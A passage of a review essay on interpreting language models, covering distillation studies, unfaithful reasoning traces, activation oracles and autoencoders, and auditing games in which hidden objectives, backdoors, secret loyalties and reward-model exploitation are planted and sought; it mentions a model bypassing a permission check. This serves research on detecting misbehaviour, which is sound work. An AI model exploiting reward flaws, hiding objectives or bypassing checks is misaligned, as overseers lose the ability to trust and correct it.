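A student may share a teacher's attitudes or knowledge and still reason differently. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, examined students' traces sentence by sentence. They let a distilled student answer new mathematics and science questions, then computed the probability of each sentence under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. The probability of a sentence is the geometric mean over its tokens,

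p = exp(average of ln pₖ),

so that long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

A sentence counts as shared if the teacher, the original student and the distilled student all give it similar probabilities. Otherwise, it is a teacher sentence if the teacher's probability is clearly higher than the original student's, and a student sentence if it is clearly lower. The remaining sentences are called boosted, because the teacher and the original student roughly agree but the distilled student usually gives a higher probability than either. With a threshold of 0.1, a sentence given 0.6 by the teacher and 0.2 by the original student is a teacher sentence. A sentence given 0.30 by the teacher, 0.28 by the original student and 0.70 by the distilled student is boosted.

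Averaged across positions in the trace, teacher and boosted sentences together made up over 70 percent of sentences. Teacher sentences were especially common early in the trace, where the student analyses the question and plans. In the distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. These results are good evidence that imitation carries over to new questions.

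Boosted sentences are a problem for anyone who reads the student to learn about the teacher, because the student has become more likely than the teacher to write them. Some of the excess is a selection effect, since the student wrote the text and so tends to assign it a high probability. Even a teacher sentence shows only that the wording is typical of the teacher. For example, the remark that a stop is a normal part of a train journey could be a teacher sentence even if the student ignores professors.

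Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, looked at whether a student inherits its teacher's attention patterns. They scored each sentence in a trace by how much attention it receives from later sentences, using the parts of the network that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They computed these scores for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the same 128 teacher traces.

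On mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the two models' scores rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. On general knowledge questions, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between the two models' top five sentences in mathematics (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) rose from 0.33 to 0.41, or from about two and a half shared sentences to about three.

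Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces. They didn't train a student on another model's traces for comparison, so training on mathematical text in general might have produced the same rise in agreement. Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of attention patterns also showed that high attention to a sentence doesn't establish that it affected the answer.

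The content of the traces may matter surprisingly little to a student's accuracy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models to answer questions about a text. Each training trace named a question type and quoted a fact as relevant. These details were right in one version of the training data and wrong in another, but both versions gave the correct final answers.

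| Test questions and student | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Overlapping events, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Overlapping events, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Web searches, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Web searches, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| Simple stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
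| Simple stories, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |

Correct traces gave better results in four of the seven comparisons and worse results in three. A student can evidently learn to write a certain kind of trace and give the right answers without those answers depending on what the trace states. The traces were short and formulaic, so the result may not hold for long mathematical reasoning, where it is harder to reach the answer without intermediate results. But it means that a student's trace can misrepresent the student's own reasoning, which makes the trace even less reliable as an account of the teacher's.

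### How much of each trace the student sees

Long traces are expensive to train on, so developers often shorten them. Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, in *Masked Distillation*, set fixed budgets of 0, 100 or 1,000 trace tokens for a student with half a billion parameters. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, studied shortening on a larger scale, with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. They had two other models rewrite the traces, which reduced them to between 9 and 21 percent of their original length on average. These are the accuracies of students of a large Qwen teacher, trained with a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA:

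| Student | Full traces | Rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B | Rewritten by Ministral-3-14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

Every student did best when trained on full traces, whichever of the two teachers they came from, but those traces also contained several times as many tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Griot and colleagues cut each full trace to the length of its Ministral rewrite. The cut traces were clearly worse than the rewrites for the Llama student and for the smallest student trained with LoRA, but about as good for the larger students.

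Students trained on the cut traces always had a lower training loss than those trained on the Ministral versions, even when they were less accurate. So a low loss doesn't show that a student has learned what matters in its teacher's reasoning.

Both ways of shortening a trace cause problems for interpretation. The first fifth of the train trace is "From 9:40 to 13:05 is 3 hours 25 minutes." A student that sees only this sentence followed by C learns none of the argument about the stop. Rewriting keeps more of the argument but adds the habits of a third model. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the rate at which students avoided harm changed with the choice of paraphrasing model, in some cases by tens of points.

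*Masked Self-Distillation* varies the budget differently. The teacher gets the prompt and the first part of its own trace, while the student gets only the prompt. Training pushes the student to continue as if it had already done the reasoning in that first part. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

The Qwen3-4B teacher solved 92 percent of networks like those in the training data, using about 6,000 tokens each. A student trained on the text of the solutions alone solved 88.7 percent with 68 tokens. Another student, trained with the reversed divergence while the teacher saw 70 percent of its trace, solved 97.5 percent. These success rates were fairly similar, but on harder networks that need six colours, the teacher solved 45 percent, the first student 11.4 percent and the second 79.5 percent. Stanton and colleagues described this pattern,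 which makes a student's success or failure on unfamiliar problems a poor guide to its teacher's.

### Behaviour that is rare in the data

Suppose the teacher does something once in every 1,000 traces. If the traces are independent, the probability that a sample of n contains no instance is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 traces has a 0.37 chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 traces, and a 0.05 chance of being absent from 3,000, the size of the datasets used by Mansurov and colleagues. A dataset needs about 3/p traces to have a 95 percent chance of including a behaviour with rate p at least once. The same limit applies to a reader trained on a few thousand prompts, like the Behavior Forecasters.

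For behaviour that depends on the prompt, p is the rate in the training data, which can be far lower than the rate on prompts that trigger the behaviour. When the prompt contains the professor's hint, the target defers to it in eight runs out of ten. If only one training prompt in 1,000 contains such a hint, the rate of deference in the data is 0.0008, and a sample of 3,000 traces has a 9 percent chance of containing no examples of deference.

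Filtering can reduce the rate of a behavior in the training data to zero. Griot and colleagues, Tang and Yen, and Kalwar and colleagues all kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. This makes sense for training a capable student, but it removes every case in which a professor's wrong suggestion changed the answer, and adding more traces filtered the same way would not restore those cases.

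Even if the sample contains an instance, the student may not learn the behaviour. One trace in 3,000 contributes very little to the loss, and most of that comes from ordinary words. A single trace is also ambiguous, so from the train trace a student could learn to defer to professors, to count stops as part of a journey, or to prefer option C. To distinguish these, it would need the same question without the professor, or other questions in which professors were wrong.

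In the refusal experiment, for example, the teachers refused about 2 to 5.5 percent of prompts even without a trigger. If they refused Dolly questions at a similar rate, the 3,000 answers contained between 60 and 165 refusals. Students trained on these answers still didn't learn to refuse when the trigger appeared, presumably because the refusals they saw had no connection to it.

Finally, someone has to observe the behaviour in the student. A student that has perfectly learned a one-in-1,000 behaviour has a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once in 3,000 runs. The chance that the training sample contains the behaviour and the student then shows it is about 90 percent, assuming the student learns it perfectly from as little as one example.

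### What a student is evidence of

A student's behaviour may come from its teacher, its base model, the format of the data or a paraphrasing step. In one of Tang and Yen's experiments, a Granite student trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, as paraphrased by Qwen2.5-7B, avoided harm 7 points more often than before training. Students of the other teachers avoided harm 18 and 29 points more often than before. Only this comparison shows that the harm-accepting teacher pushed its student towards accepting harm, because the 7-point rise alone would suggest a cautious teacher.

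The useful comparison is between students trained in the same way on the same questions but with different teachers. An outsider studying a single closed target can train the comparison student on another model's traces, and should repeat the training several times. A consistent difference between the students is evidence that something in the target's outputs causes the behaviour. The target may still behave that way for a different reason, since even models that agree on answers can differ in what those answers depend on.

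The absence of a behaviour in a student is strong evidence that the teacher lacks it only if students reliably inherit that behaviour. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the teacher has a hidden behaviour, and that a student never shows it unless the teacher has it. If students pick it up nine times out of ten, finding a student without it lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they pick it up one time in twenty, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. For triggered behaviour and training on text, the results so far are closer to the second case, so the absence of a backdoor in a student is almost no evidence that the teacher lacks one.

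Studying the student's internals doesn't avoid these limits. Redwood Research considers it plausible that training would give a student its teacher's internal structure, because the traces contain so much information about the model that wrote them. None of the experiments above tested this, so researchers still have to check whether any circuit they find in a student also exists in the target.

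## Checking whether an interpretation improves predictions of the model

Anyone who reads the train question and the target's wrong answer can guess that the professor's sentence influenced the target. If an activation reader then describes the target as deferring to an expert, the description may be true without adding anything to that guess. To find out whether an interpretation adds anything, evaluators need to compare it with what people could have worked out without it.

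### The transcript-only control

A predictor, usually a strong language model, forecasts the target's behaviour once from the transcript alone (the prompt, the answer and any visible trace) and once from the transcript plus the interpretation. The difference between the two scores is the interpretation's contribution. For the train question, the predictor might have to judge whether the target would still answer C without the professor's sentence. A strong predictor would probably get this right from the transcript alone, in which case even a perfectly faithful interpretation couldn't improve the score.

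Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them mislead. In the simulatability tests by Mayne and colleagues, about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

The result also depends on the predictor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a target model's answers to altered questions, but the gain varied a lot with the kind of alteration and the strength of the predicting model. An explanation may help a weak predictor only by pointing out what a stronger predictor would have noticed without it. The baseline should therefore use the best predictor available to the people who want the interpretation.

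### Finding odd behaviour and its cause

Many tests of explanations plant a hint in the prompt, so the likely cause is known in advance. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and three colleagues described a way to collect more varied cases. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches ordinary prompts for odd behaviour and then runs experiments to find the cause.

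The procedure begins with 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for identifying the behaviour in a single response. The investigator then edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, repeating this with different edits roughly 10 to 15 times. Another model answers the fixed question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the high-scoring cases.

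In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The error rate was about 57 percent with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Showing the function without the rest of the script made almost no difference. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly.

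The investigator's written explanations are less reliable than its measurements. In this case, it rejected the hypothesis that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, although asking Gemma to look for bugs had lowered the error rate from 87 to 43 percent. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as labels.

Each label marks as true or false a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, and as false if it was 15 or less. The researchers discard claims with changes in between. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of a change is at most about 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator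 had thought those edits worth trying.

Three filters then remove claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose effect did not reappear when another agent repeated the edit, and claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. An investigation of this quality costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, plus the cost of running the target.

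### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also make up to five calls. In each call, it could ask the oracle one question or see an autoencoder's output for up to 32 tokens. The table gives the AUC on the claims about Gemma for Opus 4.8 and two other predictor models.

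| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's score considerably worse. The differences for Opus 4.8 were within the margin of error. A similar comparison elsewhere in the study had a margin of about 0.02, so a very small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

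The researchers tried several changes to find a benefit, but none helped. They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the target, varied the number of calls and tokens, and restored the claims that the filters had removed. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

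In the test closest to reading a reasoning trace, reported in an appendix, the researchers reran the whole pipeline on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, so the transcripts included traces of up to 1,024 tokens. The transcript-only predictor reached an AUC of 0.87, and again no tool improved on it, even for the 65 percent of claims on which the predictor had been unsure, where its AUC was 0.78. The traces may have helped the predictor score higher than in the main test, but the claims were also different, so measuring the traces' effect would require testing the same claims with the traces removed. The traces were also much shorter than those of current reasoning models.

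Some of these traces left out or misstated the cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its trace included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An activation reader could in principle have revealed that the show's position mattered, so the lack of any overall benefit is informative.

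### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools did influence the predictor. For the randomNum error, the autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer between min and max, which correctly pointed to the names. In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions made the prediction worse. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, which the investigator confirmed by changing that setting. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

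A correct prediction requires information about how a feature of the prompt is connected to the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned the feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found that only three (0.6 percent) came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor had not requested, raised this to just 1.2 percent.

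Vaguer clues were more common. A judge who did not know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. The clues therefore contained some information about which claims were true, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001.

Because the descriptions rarely mentioned a causal link, the predictor tended to conclude there was none. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. A developer who used the tool this way would miss more real causes while believing that the activations had ruled them out.

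### What the test doesn't cover

CHIVE can only use behaviour whose cause can be changed by editing the prompt. Experiments can find such causes directly, so CHIVE tested the tools where they are least needed. The tools also had to be read-only, because a predictor that could alter the activations would be close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows what score is achievable under that restriction.

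Samuel Marks, one of the four researchers, discusses this in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), a forum post about the study. Marks considers the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but expects them to be more useful where behavioural experiments are hard to run. For example, developers might want to know whether a model refrained from killing someone in a simulated scenario only because it recognised a test. To check this with a behavioural experiment, they would need a version of the scenario that the model believes is real, which is very hard to build. The model's activations might provide evidence that editing the prompt could not.

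CHIVE also gives a tool no credit for suggesting a cause nobody had thought of, because every claim already includes a cause. A tool could therefore be useful for discovery even if it doesn't improve predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that interpretation tools often help when the task is to explain a particular odd response. They took four case studies from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, including one in which Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of ten attempts. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the published causes, so their wording may have hinted at them. Karvonen and colleagues accept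 that the tools can help in other kinds of search, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual descriptions.

The findings also affect how to read Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These sometimes use activation readers to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. *Would this change your answer?* points out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief, which is a causal claim. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most of these case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is usually unclear how much the activation reader added.

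### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to produce training data. They showed a target model its own earlier response, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such examples and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. To save money, they measured each rate from 10 responses instead of 30. The larger model served as its own investigator, so its improvement can't have come from a more capable model's choice of experiments.

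On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without any training on the target. This held for ordinary conversations like those in the training data and for transcripts from PETRI, a tool that tests a model's alignment through multi-turn scenarios. When the researchers restored the claims the filters had removed, the trained models beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 and 0.033. Their lead came mainly from behaviour with a vague mechanism, where practice on a particular target presumably helps more than general reasoning.

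The models also improved on planted hints, which were absent from their training data. In half of the test cases the hint had changed the answer, and in the other half the target would have given the same answer anyway. These accuracies follow from the error rates that the study reports:

| Target and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a moral conflict | 50% | 87% | 78% |
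| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a moral conflict | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time and Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. After training, the larger model still answered yes too rarely. It recognised only 11 percent of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its answer, with no false alarms. Its AUC was better than its accuracy suggests, so a lower threshold for answering yes would help. Opus 4.8 had an advantage on the exam questions because the cue sometimes pointed to the right answer. In those cases, solving the question helped it guess that the target hadn't needed the cue.

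The transfer is notable because earlier training methods had generalised much less. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) changed the target's traces instead of training it to answer questions about itself. They ran the target with and without a hint, and had another model, the simulator, read the trace and predict what the target would answer without the hint. If the simulator was wrong, the target had to rewrite its trace until the prediction was correct. Hase and Potts then trained the target to prefer the successful traces to the misleading ones.

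The method worked very well for planted hints. On one set of logic questions, the share of hint-dependent answers that a monitor detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points. For more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance or about the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, a simulator without the trace also improved, so even that gain came from the target's answers becoming easier to predict.

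The two figures use different scales. The 35 points refer to the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which gives more weight to a rare class than accuracy does. If hints change a third of the answers, a rise in detection from 12 to 87 percent adds about 25 points of accuracy, so the contrast is smaller than 35 to 2 but still large. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between hints and general changes. Even among hints, training on cues that favour an option raised the score on cues that advise against one only from 53 to 57 percent.

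The CHIVE training generalised further partly because its task is easier. A model that answers yes or no about a given edit doesn't have to find the cause itself. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to explain their behaviour in their own words, Qwen3.5-397B became better at saying when a hint had influenced it, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 percent, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models named specific edits with great confidence and were often wrong.

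### Whose knowledge does a reader report?

A reader can answer a question about the target correctly without learning the answer from the target's activations. It may instead recover the prompt's text from the activations, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion, or rely on its own general knowledge. Because oracles are trained to predict nearby words, they can answer many questions by paraphrasing those words. Such a paraphrase would not help a CHIVE predictor, which already has the text.

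In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how well these shortcuts work. They tested a reader fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle, and Patchscopes, a simpler method that inserts one activation into a copy of the model that has had no special training. The questions came from earlier studies and asked, for example, which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same base model the original text and the question, but no activations.

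For Llama 3.1-8B, the fine-tuned reader answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, Patchscopes 38 percent, and the control 64 percent. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 61, 27 and 68 percent. So good results on these questions are no evidence that a reader has found anything in the activations beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method did at least as well as the fine-tuned reader in four of six categories.

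To test whether the readers were using the target models' knowledge or their own, the researchers taught the targets facts about invented people. In one version, people usually came from the country their name suggested, and the fine-tuned reader named the right country for 72 percent of them. In another version, the researchers shuffled the facts, and the figure dropped to 3 percent. The reader's answers then matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the ones the target had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names.

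In a third version, the people and their attributes were all invented fantasy, and both readers scored zero on every question. That doesn't prove they overlooked something, because the layers they read may not have contained the facts. The shuffled version is stronger evidence, because there the readers gave answers that didn't come from what the target had been taught. The experiments used small models, older readers and mostly factual questions, so newer readers may do better.

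The same problem could arise with the train question. A reader may report deference to an expert only because language models often defer to professors. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the reader and the target would respond differently. For instance, one could give the reader activations from two targets, one that follows the professor and one that doesn't, and see whether its report changes. The prompt would be the same, so any difference would have to come from the activations.

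### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access". As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. If a language model had something similar, it would be the best at interpreting its own reasoning.

A model's accurate self-reports are not enough to show that an interpretation improves predictions of the model. Earlier researchers found that after writing a sentence, a model could correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a similar finding about whether models know when they are right, in which predictors trained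 on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes built for one model.

The usual test of whether a model has privileged access to itself is to train it and another model on the same data about its behaviour. If it has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 23,944 CHIVE examples about each. The two models were equally good at predicting Qwen's behaviour, and the same was true of Llama's.

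Other studies have found the opposite. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict three aspects of a target's internal workings, and each time the target predicted its own workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. The study found this advantage for planted hints with the same pair of models used by Karvonen and colleagues, who are not sure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile. On varied tasks, both models may also need far more data to learn the target's general habits before an advantage appears.

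Mayne and colleagues found that, without any training, a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They attribute this to the model's privileged knowledge of itself, but the other models had no record of how it usually behaves. Their result is compatible with the CHIVE finding if another model can do as well after seeing thousands of examples.

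It is still unclear whether the Behavior Forecasters need to start from the target's own weights. In the CHIVE test, another pretrained model worked just as well, but that test used a related task, two models of similar size and no reasoning traces. If the same is true for forecasting from traces, a developer with enough labelled runs could build a good forecaster for a closed model without its weights.

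## Testing readers on planted and concealed behaviour

CHIVE finds causes by editing prompts, so it can't cover a habit that nobody knows how to trigger or an objective that the target won't disclose. For these cases, researchers train a known secret, habit or objective into a model, then check whether an auditor who doesn't know what they planted can find it. They call this an auditing game. For example, they could train a model to defer to professors and to nobody else. To win, the auditor would have to identify that habit, not just report that the model makes mistakes with timetables.

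Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used fictional documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have 52 flaws. One supposed flaw was overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. It then exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. All three successful teams relied on finding the fictional documents in the training data, so the game was a weak test of tools that examine the model itself.

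### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. It could succeed using only conversation and a natural language autoencoder, whereas auditors with earlier tools had not reliably succeeded without the training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor provoked a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found autoencoder descriptions that called it a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

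The autoencoder's training text contained none of the fictional documents, but its verbaliser started from the weights of the audited model, which had learned them. Some descriptions may therefore come from what the verbaliser already knew about the documents instead of from the activation. Such descriptions could still be useful in an audit, but they would be weaker evidence about what the model was computing at that token.

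The result also depended on which layer's activations the autoencoder read. The successful one read from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool also didn't help the auditor find many more habits, and it didn't help at all when the auditor could search the corpus that contained the documents.

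The autoencoders' signs of unspoken test awareness are harder to judge, because nobody planted the awareness and its true rate is unknown. The background rate of 4 percent came from 2 flagged coding sessions out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true background rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent, so it could exceed the 5 percent cut-off for calling an evaluation suspicious. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the activations because the model might work out something it had not considered while answering, or answer dishonestly.

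### Fourteen behaviours, planted in different ways

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included secret political loyalties and inventing citations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

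The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which worked without using the target model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the chat format. The same technique was no better than conversation without the helper.

Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, but the rate stayed at about 34 percent on the corresponding conversation-trained models. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the audit, because the auditor didn't use it enough or couldn't separate the clues from noise. A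 stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

A planted behaviour is only useful for testing readers if the model actually learned it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed anything.

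### When to believe an oracle

In the secret-word task, each target has learned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle receives the target's activations and has to name the word. In *Activation Oracles*, the oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. An auditor who relies on such an oracle needs a way to tell which of its answers are correct.

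*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. The tests used four oracles, 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question, which gives 6,000 samples for each method on each oracle. The table covers three of the methods. AUC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

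| Target | Correct in free text | Correct from a list | AUC, listed candidates | AUC, agreement of 20 answers | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.940 | 0.829 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.922 | 0.724 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.531 |

The stated number is the oracle's reply when asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It is useless, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time.

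The best method doesn't let the oracle write freely. The software forces each of the 20 candidate words in turn as the answer, records the probability P(w) that the oracle gives to word w, and calculates

confidence in w = P(w) / (sum of P over all 20 candidates).

Scoring only the listed candidates helps because it excludes generic words that take up probability. Suppose the oracle gives the generic words "secret" and "password" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, the correct word "blue" 0.15, and the other 19 candidates 0.05 altogether. Its free-text answer is "secret", which is wrong. Among the candidates, "blue" ranks first with a confidence of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. In the experiment, almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates, and scoring the list recovered the right word in a third to a half of those cases.

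Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. If they are well calibrated, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 to 13 percentage points when confidence came from listed candidates, 6 to 18 when it came from agreement among 20 answers at the default sampling temperature, and 56 to 78 when it was the stated number. Five labelled secret words were enough to choose a better temperature for the agreement method.

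The list is also the method's main weakness. The confidences for the listed answers always add up to 1, so if the true answer is missing, the oracle can be very confident in a wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues point out that someone looking for an unknown objective has neither a list nor labelled examples. They suggest using the agreement among sampled answers instead, and checking the most consistent first. For the train question, an investigator could list possible causes, but would have to include "none of these" and test the oracle on cases where that is the correct answer.

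In the secret-word task, a reader can't get the word by reconstructing the target's text, because the text never contains it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a comparison close to one Li and colleagues proposed, using the same prompt with different targets. Its verbalisers were trained only on the original models, but were given activations from twelve fine-tuned copies, each hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the copy's own word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Copies of the same model received identical user messages, so the messages can't explain the difference.

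### What access decides

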